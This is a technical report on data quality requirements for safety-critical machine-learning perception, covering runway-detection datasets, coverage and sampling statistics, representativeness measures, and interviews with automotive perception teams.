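Domain experts also sort what an image shows by how much a detector should rely on it. The runway's outline and main markings are "primary concepts". A control tower is "secondary" because it may help but will be missing from some images. Vegetation, seasonal colours and nearby buildings are "tertiary" and should not affect the result, so data collectors have a reason to vary them. Testers can also check whether the detector responds to tertiary concepts, such as a row of hangars, which would mean it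 has learned to rely on the wrong features.

### Checking LARD against its requirements

Cappi and colleagues derived four data quality requirements and checked LARD against them. The checks vary in strength.

| Requirement | Check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability: synthetic images resemble real ones | Visual comparison with a real landing | A proper check remains future work |
| Completeness | Plots of aircraft positions; a world map of airports | No count of combinations |
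| Representativeness | Comparison of training and test distributions | The same generator made nearly all the images in both |
| Accuracy | Software projects known runway corners into each image | One wrong coordinate affects every image of that runway |

The representativeness check assumes that the test data already represent the ODD. If the generator makes every approach too smooth, the training and test data will match, but neither will represent the ODD. LARD contains 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings, but their camera positions and distances are mostly unknown, so they can't be used to correct the distributions.

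Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, found problems in the ODD itself. They judged some of the original approaches unrealistic. LARD also included only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. It could therefore have fully met its completeness requirement and still omitted the airports where most airliners land.

The new version covers 260 airports and uses five image sources. The sideways limit of its cone falls from 4° to 3°, but the range of descent angles more than doubles and the permitted roll far from the runway rises from 10° to 30°. Bougacha and colleagues' description of the cone as tighter is therefore only partly true, and they do not cite a source for the new limits. The permitted roll and yaw now depend on distance, which is more realistic than fixed ranges because an aircraft may still be turning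 at 5 km but should be nearly level just before landing.

Their quality control may have created a new coverage defect. They started with the 300 busiest airports and removed those with poor satellite images, a criterion unrelated to where aircraft fly. They also discarded images taken from inside a hillside or below the ground in the terrain model. Their sampling plan should have produced about 147,000 images from the five sources, but around 110,000 remain. If mountain airports lost more images than others, the dataset is sparsest where approaches are likely to be difficult. A count of rejected images per airport would show whether they did.

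### Only 64% of the training images were inside the ODD

A plot can show that samples fill the cone, but not how many lie outside it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked the recorded position and orientation for each of 12,212 LARD training images and found that 7,868 (64%) were inside the ODD's cone. The share that meets every ODD condition could be lower, because they didn't check the other conditions.

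Dario and colleagues do not explain why so many images failed, but the random noise is one plausible cause. If each of five angles independently stays within its range in 91.5% of images, all five do so in only 64%. Each angle's histogram would look acceptable, so the team has to check each image against all the limits at once.

The 4,344 images outside the cone were removed, and a small detector was trained on the rest. Without a second detector trained on all the images, we can't tell whether the removal helped. Images just outside the cone may be useful in development data, and EASA permits wider ranges for that reason.

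Images from outside the cone distort the result when they appear in verification data. The study's monitor, which rejects all such images, rejected 20.5% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. Based on the published proportions, the detector made an error on about 22% of the rejected images and 20% of the others. The distortion was small here, but finding that out required separating the two groups.

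The detector's recall was 78.1% and its precision 86.9% at a strict IoU threshold of 0.7, measured on 79 runways that were not in its training data. These figures are far too low for a landing system, but Dario and colleagues wanted to compare monitoring methods and chose a small, fast model.

### Splitting by runway

LARD has about 450 images per training runway, many of them nearly identical. As with the road signs, a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the validation data. To prevent this leakage, Dario and colleagues split the images by runway, using 22 runways for training (6,410 images) and five for validation (1,458 images).

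For safety-related applications, EASA's Issue 02 calls for test data that share no data point with the training and validation data. A random split could satisfy the wording of this rule even if it put consecutive frames in different sets, because each frame is a separate data point. A data requirement should therefore name the unit that must stay in one set, such as the landing, the runway or the airport.

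Even a split by runway can leak information between training and validation data, because the two ends of one strip are numbered as separate runways. The original LARD has 32 training runways at 16 single-runway airports, so most are probably opposite ends of the same strip. One end could be in the training data and the other in the validation data, with the same terminal and hills in view. Bougacha and colleagues avoid this by assigning whole airports, about half to training and half to testing.

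### A runway detector for a cargo aircraft

LARD has data requirements but no failure probability to derive them from. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) starts from a failure probability instead. It describes a runway detector and a way to argue for its certification. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft.

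Their illustrative hazard table gives "runway not detected" a severity of "major" and a permitted probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. This corresponds to assurance level C, where A is the strictest. The figure is fairly lenient because the detector is one small part of the aircraft. Other software checks whether the corners form a plausible runway, whether it is the expected one, and whether the estimated position has jumped. Satellite navigation and radio guidance provide independent estimates.

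The table has no entry for a runway detected in the wrong place. If such an error passed the later checks, it could give the aircraft a false location. The table rates an erroneous latitude as "hazardous", level B, and permits it once in 10⁷ approaches, a thousand times less often. The difference would matter in Europe because EASA will initially not accept learned components with items at level A or B. The detector therefore needs separate limits for misses and position errors, and the limit for position errors depends on how many the other checks catch.

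The dataset combines real and synthetic images:

| Dataset | Flights | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training, real | 45 | 23,442 |
| Training, synthetic | n/a | 5,000 |
| Validation, real | 10 | 4,067 |
| Test, real | 9 | 3,488 |

Outside suppliers label the runway edges in batches. Xwing gives them precise instructions and checks a random sample from each batch, but the paper gives neither the sample size nor the permitted error rate. EASA allows outsourcing only if the applicant sets the data quality requirements the supplier must meet, and precise instructions without a numerical requirement would not be enough.

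The synthetic images show conditions that are rare or dangerous to film, such as the sun in the camera's view or an aircraft at an unsafe angle. Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate any simulator. They keep synthetic images out of the test data, which matches EASA's preference for real test data with synthetic additions where necessary.

Experiments with LARD 2.0 support that caution. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on each of their five image sources and tested them on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the others. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. But all five are synthetic, so the experiment does not measure how well the detectors would work on images from a real camera.

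### What the failure estimate measures

Durand and colleagues estimated the detector's failure probability with an algorithm that picks simulated test conditions near the boundary between success and failure. They varied only distance and descent angle, and stopped early to show what a team should do after a bad result. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the permitted probability. They suggest improving the model or using the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

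The estimate can't be compared directly with 10⁻⁴, because it is the probability of failure at a random point of an approach, while the limit applies to a whole approach. A team would first have to decide how many missed frames, and at what distance, amount to a failed approach.

The assumed distribution of distances also affects the estimate. It puts only about 18% of the test conditions beyond 2 nautical miles, whereas an aircraft flying in from 4 nautical miles at constant speed would spend half its time there. If the failures are spread evenly beyond 2 nautical miles, correcting the distribution would nearly triple the estimate. A single assumption in a test plan can therefore introduce a representativeness defect, even when every image is sound.

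Xwing's real test data can't replace this calculation because they come from nine flights. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach with 95% confidence from flights alone would require about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure.

### Training on every runway the aircraft will use

Durand and colleagues propose "healthy" overfitting, which means training on every runway where the aircraft is expected to land. For Xwing's cargo airline, this includes 65 airports and the alternates for diversions. These runways supply 80% of the development data, and other runways supply the rest. No landing contributes images to both the training and test data, but a runway can appear in both.

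There is a good case for training and testing the detector on the same runways. A cargo airline knows in advance which runways its aircraft will use, unlike a carmaker, which cannot list the pedestrians its cars will meet. If the dataset has no images of one of those runways, the team can identify the omission and send an aircraft to collect them. Withholding known runways from training would make the test harder, but it would also make the detector worse at the runways where it will be used. The failure limit applies to the airline's own approaches, so new landings at the same runways are an appropriate test.

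But good performance on familiar runways is weak evidence of good performance on unfamiliar ones. Suppose one approach in 500 ends at an unlisted runway, perhaps after an emergency, and the detector fails on 6% of those approaches. These failures alone would add 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per approach, which is more than the allowance.

Familiar runways also change. Bougacha and colleagues found larger errors in recorded runway positions where maintenance crews had renewed the markings. A detector that has memorised a line of trees might keep reporting the threshold's old position after the airport has moved it. Testing on landings from the same month as the training data would not reveal this.

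The way a team splits its data determines which claim the test can support:

| Unit kept together | Example | What a good test score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | Durand and colleagues | New landings on known runways, in similar conditions |
| Runway | Dario and colleagues | Unseen runways, possibly at known airports |
| Airport | Bougacha and colleagues | Unseen airports, within the same image sources |

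For an airline with a fixed network, training on every runway is better, provided the ODD lists the runways by name and the aircraft ignores the detector everywhere else. The test landings should be more recent than the training data, so that they include repainted markings and new buildings. The team should also train a second version without some of the airports and test it on the omitted airports. The result would apply to a slightly different model, but a large drop in performance would indicate that the detector depends on familiar surroundings.

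Judging by the published numbers, Xwing may not have reached its own goal. The training data come from 45 flights, which could cover 65 airports only if some flights included several landings or synthetic images covered the rest.

### Which runways should have a label?

At an airport with several runways, one image may show both the runway the aircraft is approaching and one it is not. Bougacha and colleagues labeled a runway "In ODD" if the aircraft was inside its approach cone, and "Extended ODD" if the aircraft was outside the cone but within twice its limits. They trained one detector with only the "In ODD" labels and another with both kinds.

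The detector trained with both labels found 95% of the 8,178 "Extended ODD" runways in the test data, while the one trained only with "In ODD" labels found 57%. But training with both labels lowered the mAP from 0.697 to 0.627 on a test that counted only "In ODD" runways as correct. The scoring probably caused most of this drop, because it treats a correct box around a neighbouring runway as a false alarm. With a score that accepts such boxes, the detector trained with both labels reached 0.698 and the "In ODD" detector 0.688.

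There is good reason to label every clearly visible runway, since a detector trained with some left unlabeled learns to ignore real runways. But the landing system then needs another way to choose the runway to land on. Cappi and colleagues doubt that an object detector could select the correct one of two parallel runways without further support.

### The findings as failure-mode rows

None of these studies publishes a failure-mode worksheet for its data. In the table below, entries in italics are reconstructions with invented thresholds, and the rest come from the studies or follow from their published numbers.

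| Column | Coverage | Labelling | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Xwing's development data | LARD 2.0, all datasets | LARD's synthetic test images |
| Failure mode | *A runway on the airline's list has no real images* | Recorded runway corners are several metres out | About a fifth of the images lie outside the approach cone |
| Cause | *The team planned collection by flight and not by runway* | The runway database does not line up with the image source | *Random noise exceeds the limits* |
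| Effect | The detector misses the runway | *The detector learns the wrong edges and the aircraft drifts off the centreline* | *The miss rate includes approaches the aircraft should never fly* |
| Requirement | *Each listed runway shall appear in at least three landings, on different days, since its last repainting* | *Corners shall be within 0.5 m of their position in the image source* | *Every scored image shall be inside the ODD, and distances and angles shall follow recorded approaches* |
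| Published evidence | 45 training flights; no count by runway | A separate calibration for each source; no figure for the remaining error | The monitor's rejections; no comparison with real approaches |
| Evidence still needed | *Compare the airline's list with the image log* | *A second team measures a random sample of corners by hand* | *Check each image's metadata; compare with radar or ADS-B tracks* |

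ADS-B is the system by which aircraft broadcast their positions, and Bougacha and colleagues' generator can already turn its recordings into images.

Their calibration is a sensible response to the labelling problem. For each source, they photograph the start of every runway from directly above. A detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images finds the corners, and software calculates their coordinates. But this means one learned model supplies the labels for another, so a consistent error in the first would pass into every dataset. The check in the table relies on people for this reason.

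The 0.5 m limit is provisional. With LARD 2.0's camera, it corresponds to about 1.6 pixels at 280 m, the closest distance in the ODD, and less than a tenth of a pixel at 6 km. A justified limit would have to be derived from the permitted error in the aircraft's position. Cappi and colleagues treat that derivation as out of scope, and Durand and colleagues do not connect their failure probability to a tolerance for label error. Together the studies cover most of the chain from hazard to evidence, but they lack the model requirement that should link its two halves.

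### Aviation and automotive practice

Aviation has a clearer starting point for a failure limit because its safety process ties each severity class to a permitted probability. Durand and colleagues could therefore take 10⁻⁴ from a hazard analysis, whereas the miss rates in the stop-sign and pedestrian examples had to be justified from human performance, braking distance or judgement. The aviation figure still depends on the quality of the hazard table, and omitting misplaced runways from that table could do more harm than a slightly wrong probability.

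An aircraft also records most of what a team needs to check its data. Dario and colleagues used the position and orientation available for each image to find that 36% of a training set was outside the ODD. No instrument in a car records how a pedestrian was dressed or how much of a cyclist was hidden, so someone has to label those conditions. Aviation lacks this advantage for weather, light and background, and LARD's metadata do not include weather.

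EASA's DA-04 derives data requirements from qualities that every dataset needs, whereas the automotive standard ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace each dataset defect up to its effects. EASA also asks applicants to identify the learned component's failure modes, but its list of data qualities does not require them to trace defects in this way. The automotive method would therefore be a useful addition to an aviation project, especially for defects such as misaligned runway corners.

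EASA has a better way to handle requirements with no obvious parent. For example, no aircraft-level requirement implies that all images of an airport must be kept in one dataset. Under objectives DA-08 and DA-09, the applicant passes such "derived requirements" to the engineers responsible for the system's safety assessment, who determine whether the requirements affect the assessment. An automotive team that discarded every requirement without a parent could lose a similar rule that it needs for credible test results.

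Public evidence about the complete system is weaker in aviation. SMIRK's developers could observe their simulated car braking, but none of these runway studies reports a landing guided by its detector. So nobody outside the companies can tell how many missed frames, or how many metres of error, would force an aircraft to abandon the approach.

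## Statistical evidence that a data requirement is met

Many of the checks in the road and runway studies end in a plot, a visual comparison or a random sample of unstated size. A reviewer can't tell from these how large a defect might have been missed. A measurement with a margin of error is better evidence, and each type of defect needs its own measurement. Teams can count combinations of conditions to find coverage defects, re-annotate a random sample to find labelling defects, and compare the dataset's proportions with those in operation to find representativeness defects.

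### Full-combination and pairwise coverage

To measure coverage, a team lists the ODD parameters and divides each into a few values or ranges. Full-combination coverage is the share of viable combinations for which the dataset has at least one sample:

coverage = combinations with a sample / all viable combinations

Pairwise coverage is the share of possible value pairs, across every two parameters, that occur in at least one sample. A dataset can have complete pairwise coverage even if no image shows heavy rain, thick fog and severe damage together, as long as each pair of these conditions appears in some image.

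The stop-sign detector in BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) has six features, three with four values and three with three. These form 183 pairs of values from different features (3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9), compared with 1,728 full combinations. If the team adds the 43 classes of sign as a seventh feature, the number of pairs rises to only 1,086.

Pairwise coverage is almost too easy to achieve, because each image contains 15 pairs and about 20 well-chosen images could contain all 183. That is too few images for a reliable test. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore require a minimum number of samples for each pair. Engineers give each value a weight, and the minimum for a pair is the product of its two weights. If heavy rain has a weight of 10 and darkness a weight of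 5, the dataset needs 50 images of heavy rain in the dark. Samples beyond the minimum don't count towards coverage, so thousands of sunny images can't make up for missing rainy ones.

Their measure also works for groups of three or more parameters. With 20 parameters of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations of values but only 1,710 pairs of values. For groups of three, the paper gives 10,260 combinations. This appears to be an error, since 1,140 groups with 27 combinations each make 30,780.

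A coverage percentage means little without the group size and minimum count used to calculate it, because they change the result a great deal. In one example, six data points give 83% coverage when each single value needs two samples, but 17% when each pair of values needs four.

Rabe's 2026 doctoral proposal, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, separates three questions that a single percentage can blur: whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the proportions are right. Rabe has yet to run the planned trials on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes.

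### A large dataset with 3% coverage

Two 2026 studies from the German Aerospace Center apply such measures to aircraft collision avoidance. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines completeness for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its inputs are a few numbers, such as relative altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest, which are much easier to divide into ranges than images are.

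Five input variables give 55,296,000 combinations. The study assumes that the other aircraft flies level and ignores the system's previous advice, which leaves 192,000. It then removes combinations it considers harmless because the aircraft are already moving apart vertically or are too far apart vertically to come into conflict in the time left. At the maximum rate of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can close about 533 feet in ten seconds. A near-collision means a separation under 100 feet, so aircraft more than about 633 feet apart vertically cannot have one in that time. Removing both kinds of combination leaves 76,416.

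The dataset had 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations. They covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 left after the study removed those it considered harmless (2.62%). Over two thirds of the covered combinations were therefore ones the study had removed. The simulations had a different purpose, so this isn't a flaw in them. The list of missing combinations is useful because the team can turn each one into a new simulation.

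Stefani and colleagues say the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the rule about reachable altitudes, as long as the other aircraft flies level, but less so for aircraft that are moving apart. A faulty network might advise a pilot who is descending away from danger to climb back into it, and leaving those combinations out of the test could hide the fault. The biggest cut also came before either rule was applied, so the coverage figures exclude cases where the other aircraft climbs or descends.

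Their criterion is otherwise much stricter than the pairwise check EASA anticipates, since the 192,000 combinations contain only 11,120 pairs. But a single simulation covers a combination, even if the network gave the wrong advice in it. The study therefore calls coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety".

### How many labels to check

Suppose a proportion *p* of a dataset's labels are wrong. The probability that a random sample of *n* labels contains no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, this falls below 5% once the sample reaches 299 labels:

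n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.01) = 298.1

An error-free sample of 299 supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. An error-free sample of 30 supports only an upper bound of about 9.5%, because 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095. Dividing 3 by the size of an error-free sample gives a quick estimate of this bound.

An error-free sample is a demanding target. If the true error rate were 0.5%, half the permitted rate, a sample of 299 would still contain an error 78% of the time. It is more practical to plan for a few errors and check more labels:

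| Errors found | Sample needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The team has to choose its row of the table before checking any labels. If it keeps drawing new samples from the same labels until one passes, a dataset with a 1% error rate has about a 23% chance of passing within five attempts.

A sample of existing boxes can't reveal a pedestrian who has no box. To find missing labels, checkers need to annotate randomly chosen images from scratch and compare the results with the original labels. The checkers will overlook some people too. If they catch only half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 299 supports an error rate below 2%, not 1%.

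A good overall result can also hide a high error rate in one slice of the data. If 5% of the labels come from night images, a sample of 299 contains about 15 of them. Even if all 15 are correct, they show only that the error rate at night is below 18%. A data requirement that sets a tolerance for night labels therefore needs a separate sample of night labels.

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues recommend that experts check random samples, but they don't set a sample size. The formula gives the sample size if the requirement has a tolerance.

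### Why video frames don't count separately

The formula assumes that each label is an independent draw, but labels in neighbouring frames are correlated. An annotator who overlooks someone in one frame will probably overlook them in the next. Many annotation tools also copy a box from one frame to the next, including any errors in it.

Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

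effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *m* is the number of frames from each clip and *r* is the correlation between errors within a clip. With 30 frames from each of ten clips and a correlation of 0.9, the effective size is 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.9), or about 11. If none of the frames contain errors, they support an error rate below roughly 24%. One error-free frame from each of 300 unrelated clips would support a rate below roughly 1% for the same amount of annotation.

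Separate clips can also be too alike. Abbaspour and colleagues consider independence violated when all the data come from the same streets, weather and traffic. Similar images can inflate a coverage count too, so a requirement for 50 images of heavy rain in the dark should specify 50 separate scenes.

### Comparing the dataset with operation

For representativeness, the team needs a target distribution, such as the share of driving that takes place at night. It then measures how far the dataset departs from that target. The second collision-avoidance study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compares three measures. In the formulas, P is a range's share in the target and Q is its share in the dataset:

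- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the sum of P × ln(P / Q) over all ranges
- Chi-squared: the number of samples × the sum of (Q − P)² / P
- Cramér's V: the square root of chi-squared divided by the number of samples

All three measures are zero when the distributions match. Suppose night makes up 10% of operation but 50% of a test set. The KL divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.37, and V is 1.33. On the study's scales, which are rules of thumb and not regulatory limits, these count as "poor" and "fail" respectively.

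EASA lists the chi-squared test among the methods it anticipates, but on very large datasets the test rejects even tiny deviations from the target. With 1.97 million samples, it would reject a dataset with 10.1% night when the target is 10%. It rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly, and the study attributes this to the sample size. Dependence between rows probably also contributed, since the test assumes independent samples and the rows record simulated flights moment by moment.

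These are the results for four of the parameters. The last comes from a companion system that gives horizontal advice:

| Parameter | Ranges with data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 |

Relative altitude best shows what a coverage check would miss. The data reach nearly 90% of the ranges, but most samples lie within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, whereas the target spreads them out to 2,800 feet.

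It is less clear that the data are at fault. The researchers assumed the target distributions rather than measuring them from real traffic. They acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes, so the simulations may be closer to reality than the target. A poor score shows that the data and the target differ, but the team still has to find out which is wrong.

The V of 0.17 for altitude, which the study rates "good", is also hard to explain. By the formula above, a value that low means each altitude band's share must be within about 8 percentage points of its target. The study's description of the data suggests a much larger difference. The published values may come from a version of V that also divides by the number of ranges, so a team should recalculate the values before adopting the thresholds.

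KL divergence has a different weakness. It becomes infinite if a range has no data, so the study replaces the zero share with one in a million, and the score depends on that choice. For a uniform target with 100 ranges, seven empty ones would give a divergence of 0.58, a "fail", but replacing the zeros with one in a thousand would give 0.10, which is "good". The study's rule avoids the problem by requiring data in every range before it considers either measure, and altitude fails that requirement.

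### Reweighting a test set full of hard cases

Hawkins and colleagues want verification data that test a model "to breaking point", while EASA wants representative test data. One dataset can serve both purposes if the team reweights the results by slice, as in the earlier night-driving calculation:

overall miss rate = sum of (share of operation × miss rate) over all slices

Suppose 50% of the pedestrians in a test set appear at night, compared with 10% of those the car will meet on the road. The detector misses 20% of pedestrians at night and 4% by day. The raw miss rate on the test set is 12%, but weighting the two rates by the road proportions gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%.

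The additional night images reduce the precision of the overall rate only slightly. With 1,000 independent pedestrians in each half, the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points for the weighted overall rate and 2.5 points for the night rate. If the team had instead collected 2,000 pedestrians in operational proportions, only 200 would be at night, and the margins would be 1.0 points overall and 5.5 points at night. The set with extra night images is therefore clearly preferable for a safety argument.

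Reweighting depends on the operating shares. If night turned out to be a fifth of operation, the weighted miss rate would be 7.2%. Reweighting also can't correct for a slice with no samples, because the slice has no miss rate to weight.

Scenes within a slice can also be unrepresentative. If the verification team picked the most difficult night scenes it could find, 20% is the miss rate on difficult night scenes, and weighting it by the share of all night driving overstates the risk. Scenes found by searching for failures make up an unknown share of operation, so the team should keep them in a separate part of the verification data, investigate each failure, and leave them out of the average.

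### Bosch's concept for finding and filling gaps

*A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, by Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kassel, also starts from the weighted sum. It divides the ODD into subgroups, such as red cars in an urban setting, and compares each subgroup's share of the training data with its share of the ODD. It checks for gaps at three levels: a subgroup may be scarce, a class may be scarce within it, or the images of that class may look too much alike, which a simple count would miss.

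A model performs acceptably in a subgroup if the probability that it reaches the required score there is high enough, for example 95%. If the probability is too low, the concept distinguishes a data gap from a performance gap, because they call for different work. If a test contains ten pedestrians in fog and the detector finds them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%, so the team has a data gap and needs more test images. If the detector misses 40 out of 200, the team has confirmed a performance gap.

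In the first stage of the proposed process, the team generates synthetic test images from the safety requirements and looks for conditions in which the model performs poorly. It begins with small groups of parameters, as in pairwise testing, and uses larger groups only for safety-critical combinations. In the second stage, it generates synthetic training images for those conditions, mixes them with real images, retrains the model and tests it again.

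Moustafa and colleagues report no experiments, so their claim that the approach sets a new state of the art is not yet supported. The process also uses the same image generator in both stages. A detector could learn the generator's style of fog and score well on the next synthetic test without improving in real fog. The team would need some real foggy recordings to rule that out.

Their claim that even small errors in rare subgroups can significantly raise the overall risk also needs correcting. A subgroup's miss rate can get worse when it makes up a small share of the *training data*, but a small share of *operation* gives that miss rate less weight in the sum. If a subgroup makes up 1% of operation and its miss rate rises from 5% to 50%, the overall miss rate rises by only 0.45 percentage points. An average is therefore a poor safeguard for rare subgroups, and a safety requirement should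 limit the miss rate for each one.

### What a passing count shows

Abbaspour and colleagues give three example data requirements with tests for them:

| Requirement | Test | A dataset that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| The real-world test data include at least 2,200 frames | Reviewers check that the requirement is clear, verifiable and traceable | 73 seconds of one drive, at 30 frames a second |
| The training and validation data contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated | 11,000 images, all annotated, pass; 9,000 fail; 11,000 with 9,500 annotated fail | 10,000 daytime images of one street |
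| Annotated pedestrians are at most 70% hidden | 70.0% passes; 70.1% fails; 70.0% fails if someone measured it incorrectly | Images in which nothing hides anyone |

The entries in the last column are constructed, and all three datasets would be useless for a car that drives in a city at night. The totals in the tests are also chosen inputs, not results from a real dataset. They show that a checking tool accepts and rejects the right cases.

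The annotation test counts annotated images rather than annotated objects, so an image of ten pedestrians with only one bounding box could pass as annotated unless someone inspects it.

The occlusion requirement could do harm because it limits how hidden a labelled pedestrian may be. A team could comply by deleting the boxes of people who are 80% hidden while leaving the people in the images. Training would then penalise the model for detecting someone who is just emerging from behind a parked car. A safer version would require a minimum number of pedestrians at each level of occlusion up to 70%, and would exclude more heavily hidden people from training and scoring without treating them as background.

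A count can still be good evidence if the required number is justified. In the unlit-cyclist example, the 1,500 came from an experiment on how the miss rate falls as data are added, so reaching it was evidence about the miss rate. Abbaspour and colleagues publish no such justification for the 10,000 images or the 2,200 frames.

### Meeting a requirement and having the right one

A safety case needs to support the claim that the dataset meets its requirements and the separate claim that datasets meeting those requirements are good enough for safety. The AMLAS argument template separates these claims, and a railway example shows why.

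Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured pairwise coverage on RailSem19, a public dataset of views from trains and trams. It contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. But the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy. When the researchers added synthetic fog to the test images, the overlap between predicted and true regions, for tracks and other classes, fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Real fog might have a larger or smaller effect. The dataset met its coverage requirement almost perfectly, but the requirement was inadequate because it omitted fog, and counting more pairs of the existing labels would not have revealed this.

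The two claims need different evidence:

| Defect type | The dataset meets the requirement | The requirement is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Counts of independent scenes for each condition or pair | A search for unlisted conditions; experiments that add or remove data |
| Labelling | Blind re-annotation of a random sample, with an upper bound on the error rate | Experiments with deliberately damaged training labels; a worst-case calculation for test labels |
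| Representativeness | Comparison with measured shares of operation | Evidence that the compared parameters affect the miss rate; a check of how errors in the shares change the result |

A team can gather everything in the middle column without training a model. The last column is harder to fill, and for development data it eventually depends on how well the trained detector performs. For verification data, good performance doesn't show that the requirement is met, because a detector can also score well on a weak test. The team has to show that the test would have exposed an unacceptable detector.

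The label-sampling formula can give the minimum number of test signs for each pair of conditions. If a detector may miss at most 5% of stop signs under any pair, it must detect all of 59 different signs for each pair to show this with 95% confidence. There are 16 combinations of rain and fog, so the test data need at least 944 signs, and about 1,200 well-chosen signs could cover all 183 pairs. Applying the same minimum to all 1,728 full combinations would take 101,952 signs. With only 20 signs per pair, a detector that missed 10% of them, twice the limit, would still have a 12% chance of detecting all 20.

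## Interviews: how perception teams specify data

Calculations like these need inputs such as a permitted miss rate or a tolerance for wrong labels. In interviews, people who build perception systems for cars say they often lack those numbers, or that the numbers get lost between the carmaker and the annotators.

The most detailed evidence comes from Precog, a Swedish project. Between December 2021 and April 2022, its researchers held seven online group interviews with 19 people from five companies: three carmakers, a supplier and a labelling firm. They showed each group a diagram that led from data quality through annotation and model accuracy to the quality of the car's function, and asked how requirements at the two ends relate. Teams of at least three researchers tagged passages in the transcripts with codes, some prepared in advance and some added as they read. A second group checked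 the coding, and the researchers sorted the codes into themes. In a final workshop, 25 people from industry voted on which topics mattered most.

*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports the findings on data, annotation and contracts. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) covers requirements, and *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues) adds quality and development methods. All three papers draw on the same 19 interviewees, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

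*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller study based on interviews with two academics and eight people from five companies, two of them in the car industry. Two researchers coded the answers, and two others assigned the statements to themes to reduce bias.

Both studies predate ISO/PAS 8800 and record what people said about their work rather than what their specifications contained. The counts below are rough, because someone who stays silent in a group interview may agree with a colleague who spoke.

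### Requirements that are too abstract to use

Seventeen of the 19 Precog participants discussed how hard it is to break requirements down. One told Heyn and colleagues that customers usually send very abstract requirements, such as never missing a single pedestrian. The chain breaks at the model requirement because no detector can meet "never", which leaves the data team with no miss rate or distance to work from. A failure-mode row would not help, because an analyst can't show that a defect violates a requirement no detector can meet. The team first needs a calculation like the one that derived 50 m from braking distance.

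The chain also fails at the data requirement. An engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that the accuracy a function needs can be estimated, but that annotation precision depends on how the developers' software works. Details get lost as the requirement passes from team to team. Recording a provisional threshold in a row would help a little, but someone would still have to run an experiment to replace it.

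Two participants described the opposite problem, in which a client set precise requirements that its own data could not meet. For example, a client might want boxes accurate to 10 cm around pedestrians with only two lidar points. Labelling a small sample before signing the contract would reveal the mismatch more cheaply than any worksheet.

In the smaller study by Heyn and colleagues, six interviewees said they had no requirements for the variety of their data and no criteria for its completeness. One team had agreed to collect images in "varying weather conditions" without knowing what that meant. A coverage row would help a good deal, because the analyst has to name a condition and count its samples.

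Four interviewees in that study raised a possible objection to failure analysis. They could see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they could not describe how it fails internally. This is a serious obstacle to an FMEA of the model's components, but it matters less for an FMEA row about the dataset, because a team can measure the miss rate on unlit cyclists without knowing how the model works.

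### Scenarios and a moving ODD

Since teams struggle to write requirements in advance, many derive them from scenarios. One participant described working from a database of scenarios based on real-world driving. Another described a loop in which the team records data, labels them, trains a model, checks the balance of classes and asks for more examples of the scarce ones. The model's uncertainty also guides the choice of new images.

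These are sensible ways to improve a dataset, but they can miss a condition that no car has recorded, and a model can give wrong outputs with high confidence in that condition. The derivation again fails at the data requirement. A row in the safety analysis helps only if someone thinks of the condition, for example in a guide-word session.

Twelve of the 19 interviewees discussed ODDs. A safety engineer told Heyn and colleagues that developers add limits to the function until the remaining triggering events are acceptable. This is a legitimate way to reduce risk, but each change to the ODD can create or remove a coverage defect. If the team drops snow from the ODD and later restores it, it must also restore the rows about snow. Each row should therefore include the version of the ODD it refers to.

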